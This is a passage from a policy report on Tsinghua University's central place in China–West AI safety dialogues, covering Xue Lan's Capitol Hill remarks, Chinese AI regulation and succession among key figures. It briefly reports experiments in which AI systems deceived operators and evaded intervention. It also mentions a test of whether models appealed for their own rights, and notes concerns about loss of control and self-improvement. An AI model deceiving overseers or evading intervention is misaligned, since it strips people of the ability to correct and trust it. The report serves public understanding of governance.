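I-AIIG has addressed AI's risks as well as its role in development. In 2025 it helped to organise a Geneva roundtable on catastrophic risks, which Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Roundtable* describes, and Russell spoke to diplomats at its 2026 side event. The problem is more who hears about those risks. I-AIIG's most detailed discussions of frontier risks in July 2026 were private meetings of a few dozen people, while its largest public event was mostly about sharing and applying AI. A minister from a country with no AI safety specialists could easily have seen only the public event.

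That division is also defensible. The United States and China, the two governments that matter most for frontier AI, now have their own talks, and participants in the Brookings discussion doubted that the UN could achieve much on issues such as open-weight models unless the two agreed. On this view, the UN should spread knowledge and bring in other countries while Washington and Beijing work on the most dangerous systems. But other countries would then depend on two rivals to manage a risk that could affect everyone. The Dialogue's meeting in New York in May 2027 is their last chance to raise that risk under its present mandate.

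## Xue Lan on Capitol Hill and in the Chinese press

About ten weeks before the UN meeting in Geneva, Xue spoke at the US Capitol, where many politicians regard Chinese AI as a threat. About three weeks after the meeting, the Communist Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, published its interview with him on China's part in governing AI. He made many of the same points in both, but said more in the interview about losing control of AI.

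### A panel, not a hearing

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont held the event at the Capitol on the evening of 29 April 2026. I-AIIG dates it to 30 April because it was already 7 a.m. that day in China, from where Xue and Zeng Yi joined online. The other speakers were Max Tegmark and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal. The discussion lasted about 75 minutes and anyone could watch it live, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026).

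Senator Bernie Sanders organised the event as a public discussion, not a committee hearing. He asked all the questions, and no other member of Congress speaks in the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. The audience was mostly congressional staff and progressive activists, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*. Sanders introduced Xue as the chair of China's expert committee on AI governance and a senior fellow at Brookings.

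Sanders began by asking whether it was an exaggeration to give AI a 10 to 20 per cent chance of wiping out humanity. Tegmark and Krueger thought the risk was higher, and Zeng agreed that the danger was real. Broadband Breakfast reported that all four panellists considered such warnings justified, but the transcript has no answer from Xue, whom Sanders asked about international cooperation instead. Zeng also named Xue as one of the people behind the statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. Xue neither confirmed nor corrected this, so it is unclear whether he signed.

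### Why international efforts fall short

Xue told Sanders that the international response to AI's dangers was "not enough and not very effective". He mentioned the AI summits, the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue, and regional and bilateral talks, and called these efforts fragmented.

He gave three reasons. The risks are very uncertain, so people may not see what is coming. AI also changes much faster than the rules for it, which policy scholars call the pacing problem. Finally, geopolitical rivalry makes it hard for the leading AI countries to design safeguards together.

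These problems make each other worse. When nobody can say how likely a disaster is, a government can easily decide that falling behind a rival is the greater danger. By the time the evidence is clearer, developers may have moved on to models that behave differently.

Sanders and Tegmark both cited the nuclear agreements between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev as a model. Xue later said in an August television interview with the business broadcaster Yicai (第一财经) that people know exactly what a nuclear weapon does, but much about AI is unknown, according to Yicai's report *AI狂飙，如何踩住“刹车”？* (2026). He still thought that governments could borrow from nuclear non-proliferation by setting red lines in the form of technical standards.

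He had become more hopeful about institutions by October, when he published an essay saying that global AI governance had moved during 2026 from forming a consensus to building institutions.

### Agile and adaptive regulation

When Sanders asked what China was doing about AI's risks, Xue described two ideas. One was "agile governance," under which regulators should act quickly, accept that a new rule will have gaps, and fix them later. Governments and companies should stop playing "cat and mouse" and look for risks together. Regulators should also avoid heavy punishment where it may not work, unless there is a clear danger to the public interest.

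"Adaptive governance" means building the whole system in stages. According to Xue, China started with general principles from the committee that he and Zeng serve on, rather than trying to write one comprehensive AI law. He then pointed to laws on personal information, data security and cybersecurity as the legal foundation, and to narrower rules for new technologies, such as the 2023 interim measures on generative AI. Companies have added voluntary commitments.

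I-AIIG later published its own version of his answers, *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026). I-AIIG calls it a transcript, but the wording differs from what he said. In this version, regulators should avoid heavy punishment "when nudge may work", which would mean trying persuasion first even where a fine would be effective. The text also leaves out an exchange about children and includes a question about geopolitics that Sanders did not ask in that form. It may come from prepared notes, and Pekingnology's transcript is the better guide to what the audience heard.

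### How well the rules fit his description

Xue's account of the speed of regulation is accurate. China's internet regulator published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the final measures took effect that August. The regulator also softened the rules after consultation. The draft would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate, while the final text asks them to take effective steps to improve its accuracy.

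The record on punishment is more mixed. The personal information law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of annual turnover for serious violations. In 2022 the regulator fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan, or $1.2 billion, citing all three laws that Xue named. It said Didi had created serious security risks, so the case arguably falls under his exception for the public interest, but the exception is then broad enough to cover the country's best-known technology fine.

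The biggest gap concerns loss of control. The three laws deal mainly with data and networks. The generative AI measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that only develop models or use them internally. Providers whose services could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures also ban violent material, pornography and content that threatens state power. An amendment to the cybersecurity law, in force since January 2026, calls for closer monitoring of AI risks, but only in general terms. None of these texts requires a company to check, before it starts using a model internally, whether the model could deceive its developers or improve itself.

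"Learning by doing" is a poor method for handling the risk that Sanders had called the meeting to discuss, which was losing control of a very capable system. Regulators can repair an imperfect rule after a data leak or a wave of fake videos, but they might not get a second chance after a loss of control.

Xue acknowledged that the system had "weaknesses and problems here and there", but he did not name them. He had been more specific at the China Development Forum in Beijing on 23 March, five weeks before the panel. According to the China Development Research Foundation's summary, he said there that governance of AI agents should move from content safety to behavioural safety. This is close to the main criticism an outsider could make of the rules he described in Washington.

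Xue's answer about children also showed how broad the Chinese rules are. When Sanders asked about screen time and mental health, Xue said that China regulates online information to keep it safe for children and society, then moved on to fake news and rules meant to keep information accurate. Sanders did not ask him or Zeng about censorship. Zeng later returned to the question about children and gave a more relevant example, new rules from ten ministries on human-like chatbots. The rules restrict services that offer children very close relationships with an AI.

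### Whether there is a race

Xue wanted to replace what he called the "inaccurate narrative" that China and the United States are in an AI race. He said that many leading companies come from those two countries today, but a disruptive invention could change that, as has happened in other industries. He instead described a global race among companies to build the best model that is also safe and reliable.

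His point about new competitors is reasonable, but it does not rule out a race between the two governments now. In July Xue himself doubted that any other country could develop the largest models. *Leading Global AI Governance by Expanding the Supply of International Public Goods*, an August 2026 article he wrote with Chen Ying of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, also uses the language of a race. It credits China with a "historic leap" from "running alongside" others to "leading" in several fields.

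His description works better as a proposal. If customers and governments rewarded the safest model, companies would have a reason to compete on safety. Joshua Cooper Ramo, an American business adviser who shared the stage with Xue in Beijing in March, had made a related argument that AI need not have a single winner, since Apple's and Google's phone systems have thrived side by side.

### The work Xue proposed

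Xue suggested that the two countries find "safe zones" where their interests overlap despite the rivalry, an idea he raised at the UN that July. Safety was his main example because "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe". He said scientists could develop safety standards, technologies and protocols together. He also wanted both countries to help poorer ones get access to AI, and said a world in which a few countries and companies held the most powerful tools would be frightening.

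I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) gives a longer list, including mutual recognition of standards and shared systems for monitoring risks. Those would be much larger commitments. Mutual recognition would require each government to accept the other's test results, which isn't necessary for two groups of scientists to write a standard together. Xue did not mention mutual recognition in the transcript, so the institute seems to have expanded his proposal afterwards.

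### American reactions

Much of the criticism came before anyone had spoken. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". He compared this to asking Hugo Chávez, Venezuela's late president, for economic advice, according to Domino Theory. The Daily Wire reported that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called China's involvement "concerning".

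Bessent's accusation does not fit what Xue went on to say. Xue described Chinese rules and proposed joint work, but gave no advice on American law. The two men do disagree about who should set standards. Bessent also wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard", while Xue wanted the countries to develop standards together.

Other critics objected to the guests' ties to the state. Fox News (2026) described Xue and Zeng as officials linked to the science ministry. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told Fox News that he respected Sanders's concerns about AI but that Americans should not discuss them in partnership with the Chinese Communist Party. Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman, pointed out that Beijing had just blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI start-up Manus. He asked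 why Sanders would offer China a seat at the table while it was shutting American companies out.

Xue is a professor with advisory posts, so "officials" overstates his position, but the concern behind the word is fair. Two days before the panel, the *People's Daily* had featured him in an interview column on studying Xi Jinping's political thought. He had also chaired the committee whose principles he described to Sanders, so he was partly assessing his own work. Listeners had good reason to check his account against the rules, but not to dismiss it.

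Several critics linked the panel to a bill Sanders had introduced in March to halt construction of new AI data centres. The Daily Wire wrote of a campaign by Sanders and his "Chinese allies" to scale back AI. But in June, at the World Economic Forum's summer meeting in China, Xue urged governments to build data centres and energy supplies as well as write rules, according to the Chinese technology site TMTPost. He also complained that people paid too much attention to the contest between frontier models and too little to how slowly companies and universities were adopting them.

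The hostility continued after the event. In an editorial, *The Washington Post* called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy and wrote that Xue and Zeng had argued for involving the UN. The transcript only weakly supports this claim about Xue, who mentioned the UN's work mainly as part of a fragmented and ineffective system. On Fox, Republican Senator Dave McCormick called Sanders's approach "crazy" and cited Chinese espionage and theft of technology.

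Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, scientists from the two countries could do the same, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). Tegmark answered more fully during the panel, saying that Reagan and Gorbachev did not trust each other, but each knew that the other did not want a nuclear war. Similarly, he argued, neither Washington nor Beijing would want to lose power to a machine. This argument depends on both governments believing that superintelligence would escape their control, because a government that expected to control it would still have a reason to race.

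Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) noted that Sanders was breaking with both parties. Even Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said the government should talk to China only from a position of strength.

Bessent's position was close to that. Two weeks after his attack on the panel, he was in Beijing discussing AI safeguards with Chinese officials. He said China was interested because the United States was ahead, Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Sanders welcomed the talks in his Senate office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, but wanted far more from them, including progress towards a treaty banning superintelligence. There is no sign that the panel influenced the talks, which the governments were already considering.

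### What Xue told Chinese audiences

The China Development Forum brings together senior Chinese officials, foreign executives and scholars, while the *People's Daily* mainly addresses readers in China. The table compares what Xue said in each with his answers in Washington.

| | Development Forum, March | Capitol Hill, April | *People's Daily*, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | AI agents | International cooperation | China's role and AI's effect on people |
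| Loss of control | People must be able to trace and stop what agents do | Little direct discussion | The most concerning risk |
| Chinese regulation | Should move from content to behaviour | Balanced, with some weaknesses | More proactive than anywhere else |
| The United States | Not mentioned in the summary | A partner for safety research | Little reason to expect more from it now |

Xue's forum remarks were the most technical. He cited an evaluation that found security problems in 36.8 per cent of 3,984 add-ons for OpenClaw, a popular tool for running AI agents. He warned that agents can make things up when they reason, act, perceive or remember, and that they could displace more workers. His remedies included limiting agents' permissions, monitoring them throughout a task, and clarifying the platform's duties and what the user has authorised. He also called for retraining and social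 security for workers, which he did not bring up in Washington.

In the *People's Daily* interview, Xue explained why Europeans and Americans are more anxious about AI than Chinese people are. Western societies went through the painful early stages of past industrial revolutions, he said, while China received those technologies once they were mature. He credited Xi with "vision and foresight" and China with a strong sense of responsibility. On Capitol Hill he had mentioned neither Xi nor the Party. The interviewer invited much of this praise, at one point asking what AI governance revealed about Chinese Communists.

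Xue's remarks differed in substance as well as tone. In April he told Sanders that China and the United States had common interests and could work together. In July he declined to comment further on the United States but said there was little reason to expect more from it at present, which made China's leadership more important. The two statements are compatible, because someone can want cooperation without expecting it soon. In the August television interview, however, he treated the two governments' agreement to hold talks as a sign that countries were now willing to act.

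His assessment of Chinese regulation changed more. In July he repeated that governance tends to lag behind technology, but he no longer mentioned weaknesses in China's system. The August article, which he wrote with Chen, who works at a research centre on Xi's thought, went further. They wrote that the Chinese model prevents risks from building up without stifling innovation, and accused "certain countries" of using AI governance to protect their technological lead. This account of Chinese regulation is much more favourable than the one Xue gave Sanders's audience, but it is impossible to tell which of them chose the wording.

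The Chinese texts are more alarming about loss of control. Xue told the *People's Daily* that humanity must keep ultimate control of AI and must not let it reach the point of improving itself unaided. He noted that more people in the industry were asking whether it was time to pause. When the interviewer asked if a pause could work, he described the danger of self-improvement but did not say yes or no. Xue and Chen added that in experiments AI systems had deceived their operators and evaded intervention, though so far mainly in simulations.

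The contrast is partly due to the format, because Sanders asked only the other panellists about losing control of AI. But Xue, like Yao in Shanghai, gave his starkest warnings to a Chinese audience.

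## Why so many channels run through Tsinghua

The other Chinese speaker on Sanders's panel, Zeng Yi, works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so foreigners who want to discuss AI risks with Chinese experts have options outside Tsinghua. Yet they keep returning to it. The reason might be Tsinghua's American ties, its access to the state, its technical standing, its mix of scientists, policy scholars and diplomats, or the habits of foreign organisers.

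| Channel | Foreign partner | Tsinghua institute | Participants | Product | Link to government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, since 2023 | Safe AI Forum, and before it FAR.AI | IIIS and AIR at first, later also I-AIIG and CISS | Mostly scientists | Public statements | Scientists show officials the finished text |
| Security dialogue, since 2019 | Brookings | CISS | Security experts and former officials | Glossaries and private war games | Former officials on both teams, but no mandate |
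| Joint texts, 2023–26 | Bengio, Russell and several non-profits | None; people take part as individuals | Mostly scientists | Papers, reports and appeals | Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Reports |
| CnAISDA, since 2025 | Foreign AI safety institutes and experts | I-AIIG and IIIS are the most active | Scientists and policy scholars | A founding proposal, panels and private sessions | Official support, but no powers |
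| Events around the UN, since 2020 | UN agencies and the UN University | I-AIIG | Policy scholars and diplomats | Forums and a research hub | UN agencies are partners |
| Capitol Hill panel, 2026 | Senator Bernie Sanders | I-AIIG, through Xue | Four researchers | A public discussion | One senator's event, not a hearing |

Foreigners initiated contact in only some of these cases. Brookings approached Fu, and Sanders invited Xue, but I-AIIG organises its own events around the UN and helped launch CnAISDA. An explanation therefore has to cover both why foreigners choose Tsinghua and why Tsinghua seeks these roles.

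The table alone is a weak test of any explanation, because it lists only channels that include Tsinghua, and the same few people appear in most rows. Comparing Tsinghua with other Chinese institutions is a better test. If one of them shares an advantage with Tsinghua but has far fewer channels, that advantage is probably not enough to explain why Tsinghua has so many.

### American ties

Tsinghua opened in 1911 to prepare Chinese students for American universities. The United States financed it by returning part of the indemnity China owed after the Boxer uprising. Singer and colleagues think this origin and the university's later foreign partnerships make it a natural part of China's conversation about AI policy.

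Few of the channels grew out of old university partnerships, so history is not the main reason there are so many. The talks with Brookings grew out of a security conference, and four scientists started IDAIS. Tsinghua's American connection was also broken for a long time, because the government rebuilt the university on the Soviet model in 1952 to focus on engineering.

Peking University has a similar past. It occupies the former campus of Yenching University, which American missionaries founded. It also runs an English-language master's programme that recruits around the world. It belongs to CnAISDA but is much less central to it than Tsinghua is, and none of the four founders of IDAIS came from Peking University.

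Tsinghua's equivalent programme is at Schwarzman College, named after the American financier Stephen Schwarzman. Singer and colleagues report that about 80 per cent of its students come from outside China. Some of them may become useful contacts for the university, but the college admitted its first class only in 2016 and organised none of the channels in the table. Its clearest connection to those channels is its dean, Xue.

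Tsinghua has also had close ties with Google. In 2018 the university opened an Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with the computer scientist Zhang Bo as dean and Yao as head of the academic committee. According to Synced's *Tsinghua University Launches Institute For AI; Hires Google’s Jeff Dean As Advisor*, the university announced the institute at a joint symposium with Google, and Dean, Google's AI chief, joined a Tsinghua advisory committee. However, Google has not organised any of the safety channels.

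The leaders' careers matter more than the university's founding. Yao, Zhang and Xue all earned doctorates in the United States and worked there. Yao later gave up his American citizenship, according to Ling's *President Xi acclaims AI expert Andrew Yao who renounced US citizenship*. All three know how American institutions work and can speak to American scientists as former colleagues. But this background doesn't fully explain Tsinghua's role, because many other senior Chinese researchers trained in America and most of them have no part in these talks.

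### Access to the state

Political access may explain Tsinghua's position, because foreign experts who hope to influence China need to meet people whom officials listen to. In support of this, there is evidence that the university can put foreigners in touch with officials and that the government uses the university to reach foreigners.

Xue advises the State Council, and Fu was a vice minister. Xi Jinping studied at Tsinghua in the 1970s. Chen Jining, the Shanghai party secretary who met Hinton and Yao in 2025, was the university's president from 2012 to 2015. Singer and colleagues write that academics are often the main channel for policy ideas in China. University presidents are usually Party officials, which keeps a university's priorities in line with the state's.

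The best-known sign of favour is a letter that Xi sent to Yao in June 2024, 20 years after Yao joined Tsinghua. Yao had written first, describing his teaching and research and promising to contribute to the "great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation", a slogan of Xi's. Xi praised Yao's dedication and asked him to keep finding ways to train innovative people and to help China become self-reliant in science and technology, according to Xinhua's *Xi replies to Tsinghua professor, urging more contributions to education, science* (2024).

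Xinhua's account doesn't mention the dangers of AI, so the letter is no evidence that Xi was taking Yao's advice on safety. But Xi's public praise may have made it easier for Yao to speak bluntly. About three weeks later, Yao gave his warning in Shanghai that humans could be "eliminated", though he might have said the same without the letter.

A meeting in October 2026 shows the government using the university to reach foreigners. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest body, met the advisory board of Tsinghua's School of Economics and Management. Tim Cook, long the head of Apple, chairs the board, which consists of business executives, heads of business schools and scholars from around the world. They mainly discussed the development and governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory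 board members* (2026).

Ding invited the board members to support WAICO, the AI organisation that China had launched in July. They praised China's progress in AI and said they would stay committed to the Chinese market. The meeting was at a higher level than almost anything the safety scholars have arranged, but it was mainly about business and diplomacy, and Xinhua does not mention Yao, Zhang, Xue or Fu. The board dates from 2000, when Zhu Rongji, then China's premier, was the school's dean. Chinese leaders were therefore meeting influential foreigners through Tsinghua long before anyone there worked on AI safety.

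Scientists outside Tsinghua also have access to the Chinese government. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. Three months later, according to Concordia AI, he warned that AI could escape human prediction and control once it ran its own training. The Chinese government nominated Zeng, not Yao, to the advisory panel of the first International AI Safety Report. Official talks with Washington resumed in September 2026 as part of the two countries' trade negotiations, Global Times reported.

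Some rivals are closer to the government than Tsinghua is. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, where Da Wei used to work, also argues for cooperation on AI. In an essay published during Trump's visit in May, it warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. But American researchers have long linked this think tank to the Ministry of State Security, which would make many foreign scientists hesitate to work with it. CAICT belongs to the industry ministry. Tsinghua has several professors who advise officials but are not officials themselves, which makes them easier partners.

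### Technical standing

If foreigners came for technical knowledge, they would go to whoever does the best work on making AI safe. Tsinghua is a leading university in the field, and Logogram's newsletter article *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* ranks it and Peking University as the top two in China. But much of the work that most resembles a foreign AI safety institute's happens elsewhere.

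In *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (October 2024), Elmgren and Guest looked for Chinese bodies that did the same work as the British and American AI safety institutes. They divided that work into technical research and evaluations, standards, and international cooperation. CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence did all three, while I-AIIG did only international cooperation. Elmgren and Guest therefore recommended I-AIIG to foreigners as a partner for cooperation, and CAICT and the Shanghai laboratory for evaluations.

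This comparison understates Tsinghua's technical strength a little, because the table assesses only I-AIIG at Tsinghua and leaves out Yao's institute. Even so, its rivals had done substantial technical work. The Shanghai AI Laboratory had built SALAD-Bench, which tests, among other things, whether a model will help with biological, chemical or cyber weapons. IAPS, the think tank that published the study, reports in its summary, *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, that CAICT's Fangsheng test platform covered gender bias, violent content and "public order and morality", and apparently checked whether models appealed for rights of their own.

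The division of labour has lasted. CAICT has invited Chinese companies to register for its 2026 safety assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs the AI safety group at TC260, the standards body. None of the group's four vice-chairs is from Tsinghua. They come from CAICT, two cybersecurity bodies and a research institute of the police ministry, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

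At the group's first meeting, in March, Zhou proposed looking for ways for countries to recognise each other's test results. I-AIIG has suggested the same to foreigners, but Zhou's group is much better placed to work out the details. Concordia AI, which belongs to no university, also runs a platform for monitoring the risks of frontier models. In August 2026 it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold, according to the home page of its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*.

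Technical standing does help to explain the scientists' dialogues, mainly because of Yao. He won the Turing Award, as did Bengio and Hinton, so they meet him as an equal even though his research was in the theory of computation. The award made him a natural choice for these dialogues, but it does not qualify anyone to test a model, and foreign governments that want such tests go to other institutions.

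### Scientists, policy scholars and diplomats together

Tsinghua's mix of people should matter most for subjects that no single profession can handle. It should therefore attract talks on what governments should do about a failing model, with technical testing going to laboratories.

A July 2025 workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI is a good example. The participants had to think about how a model might fail, who would notice, and what one government would tell another. Concordia AI reported that it hosted the workshop with CISS, I-AIIG, the Carnegie Endowment and two groups from Oxford. CnAISDA's private session on critical infrastructure a year later was similar, with IIIS also among the hosts.

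Tsinghua's mix of experts helps explain how the channels grew, but not how the oldest ones began. The talks with Brookings started before I-AIIG existed and involved few AI scientists, and Xue and Fu joined IDAIS only at its second meeting. A partner usually came for one kind of expert and later found the others nearby.

Shanghai is the best comparison because it has nearly all the same skills spread across separate institutions. The Shanghai AI Laboratory builds and tests models. Fudan University has a centre for global AI governance, where Cai Cuihong is deputy director. Song Haitao of the UN scientific panel has his own institute, with support from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Lu Chuanying of the Brookings talks is a vice dean at Tongji University.

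These people meet, especially at the World AI Conference each July, but a foreign partner who wants to reach all of them has to deal with several institutions. At Tsinghua, the leaders' posts overlap, so one colleague can introduce the rest. This advantage depends less on the shared campus than on the handful of people who hold these posts, and another university could copy it with a few appointments.

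Zeng comes closest to combining the roles in one person. He researches brain-inspired AI, directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and has briefed the UN Security Council on AI risks, including the risk of extinction. His institute appears to test Chinese models, which I-AIIG does not do. But Zeng does not work alongside a security centre like CISS, and his institute is not a member of CnAISDA.

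### People who already know one another

Organisers of international meetings have little time and need speakers who will turn up, speak English and not cause a scandal. The safest choice is someone who did well at the last meeting. If this habit of reinviting people explains much of Tsinghua's prominence, the same foreign names should recur as well as the same Chinese ones, and Tsinghua should supply fewer of the speakers when organisers recruit in other ways.

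The same people appear in several of these channels. Max Tegmark spoke at I-AIIG's first forum in 2020, at CnAISDA's launch in Paris and on the Sanders panel with Xue. Bengio and Russell worked with Yao and Zhang on several projects. Two donors, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, have each been involved in more than one channel.

The UN took open applications for its scientific panel and chose nobody from Tsinghua. This is the closest thing to a test of what happens without personal invitations, but one selection is weak evidence. Shanghai Jiao Tong University credits Song, one of the two Chinese members, with work on more than 100 technical standards and with leading a centre that cooperates with over 30 countries, so he had a strong record outside the safety networks.

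Zhang Bo's absence also suggests that habit helps determine who takes part. Logogram names him among the Chinese scientists who have spoken out most about AI risks, and notes that he has received less attention in the West than some others. He is a Tsinghua professor and led its Institute for Artificial Intelligence, yet he signed none of the first four IDAIS statements. He is over 90, which may be explanation enough. Still, being at Tsinghua and worried about AI has not been sufficient to make someone a regular at these meetings.

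The most likely explanation is that political access and personal reputation brought the first invitations, habit brought more, and the mix of experts let Tsinghua take on new subjects as they came up. The university's American history mattered much less. Brookings came to Fu because of her standing and her conference, and Yao already had the Turing Award when IDAIS began. Habit cannot explain why foreigners first approached Tsinghua, or why I-AIIG organises events on its own initiative.

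### Where Tsinghua is the main interface

Tsinghua is often the best place for a foreign expert to start, but it is China's main point of contact on AI safety only for some kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Who leads on the Chinese side | Is Tsinghua the main interface? |
|---|---|---|
| Unofficial security talks with Americans | CISS, with experts from other universities | Yes, in the longest-running case |
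| Scientists' statements on extreme risks | Yao and Zhang, with people from several laboratories | Largely |
| First contact with foreign AI safety institutes | CnAISDA, whose address is at Tsinghua | Yes |
| Testing frontier models | Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and the Beijing Academy | No |
| Technical standards | TC260 | No |
| Seats on UN expert bodies on AI | Zeng, Song and others | No |
| Official talks with Washington | Government ministries | No |

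The label fits best when the work is conversation. A foreign institute that contacted CnAISDA through Tsinghua to propose a joint test would soon need to talk to someone else, and Tsinghua might help most by making the introduction. According to AI Frontiers, CnAISDA's leaders include Zhou Bowen, who chairs the TC260 safety group, and CAICT's Wei Kai, one of its vice-chairs.

Other institutions are also active in the areas where Tsinghua leads. IAPS describes the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence as closely involved in IDAIS, and the academy's annual conference had brought Russell and other foreign safety researchers to Beijing. CISS itself acknowledges this. Xiao invited Lu from Tongji and Yao Xu from Fudan's AI governance centre to an episode of its discussion series on the US–China talks, and CISS introduced its guests as having extensive experience of Track II dialogues.

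The largest gap in Tsinghua's connections is with Chinese AI companies. Tang Jie connects the university to Z.ai, and Zhang and AIR have many industrial partners, but nobody at Tsinghua can speak for DeepSeek or Alibaba. Foreigners who want to know what a company will do before releasing its next model have to ask it directly.

### What seven years of contact are worth

The strongest argument for relying on one university is that personal trust takes years to build and is easy to lose. The CISS-Brookings talks continued through the gap in official talks. The participants already had a method for comparing definitions, so they could move from autonomous weapons to loss of control without starting again. Xiao and colleagues report that Track II talks now also cover AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological risks.

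Continuity matters more when new contacts are hard to make, as Xiao thinks they now are. A young scientist in Beijing today may find it much harder to form friendships with Americans like those Yao, Zhang and Xue made while living in the United States. Their successors will inherit some introductions but may not have the same decades of shared work.

Relying on one university also has drawbacks. If Xue or Fu lost favour in Beijing, or if Washington restricted dealings with Tsinghua as it did with the Beijing Academy, several channels would suffer at once. The Tsinghua group also holds a minority view, so foreigners who have met only Yao and Xue could easily misjudge Chinese opinion and expect stricter rules than China is likely to adopt.

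### Age and succession

Yao, the oldest of the four, is now about 80, based on the age of 78 that Xinhua gave in June 2024. Fu is in her early seventies, Xue in his late sixties and Zhang about 60. None of them has announced plans to withdraw from the dialogues, but only Zhang is likely to remain active for another 15 years or so.

Xu Wei is the most likely person to take over some of Yao's role. He has already taken part in IDAIS, the Singapore Consensus and CnAISDA. He works on safety benchmarks, so he may be a more useful partner than Yao on testing. But he does not have a Turing Award, and a Politburo member is less likely to make time for him than for Yao.

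A dean's contacts do not automatically pass to his successor. Liu Yang became dean of AIR in 2025, but Zhang still signs the statements and sits on the steering committees. This is reasonable while Zhang is willing, since organisers invited him for his experience, not his title, but it has given Liu few chances to become known abroad.

CISS has prepared best for succession. Da Wei runs the centre, Sun Chenghao writes regularly about the official talks, and Dong Ting works on the glossary. Xiao has become the public face of the dialogue with Brookings. She was on stage with David Edelman when he described the talks at a UN conference in Geneva in 2026, and Ryan Hass called her his "Chinese counterpart" in the Brookings podcast. Fu's rank and her years as an ambassador will be harder to replace, particularly if the talks need help from senior officials.

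It is less clear who would succeed Xue. I-AIIG has capable vice deans in Xiao and Liang Zheng, but the institute cannot pass on Xue's place on the government's expert committee or his role as a State Council adviser. In December 2026 Yang Bin, a senior university official who chairs I-AIIG's management committee, spoke for Tsinghua at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in Hong Kong, mainly about AI in education, according to Xinhua. He can give the institute the university's backing, but that is a different job from explaining Chinese regulation to a foreign audience.

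Tsinghua therefore relies heavily on Xiao, who knows the security experts, the policy scholars and the foreign partners. If she moved to another post, as Chinese university officials often do, Tsinghua would lose its main link between I-AIIG and CISS.

Tsinghua has begun to share some of the work, organising the December forum jointly with the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and the National University of Singapore. Foreign partners could help spread the work further by inviting people from Fudan, CAICT or the Shanghai AI Laboratory to meetings that Tsinghua already hosts, ideally while Yao, Xue and Fu can still make the introductions.
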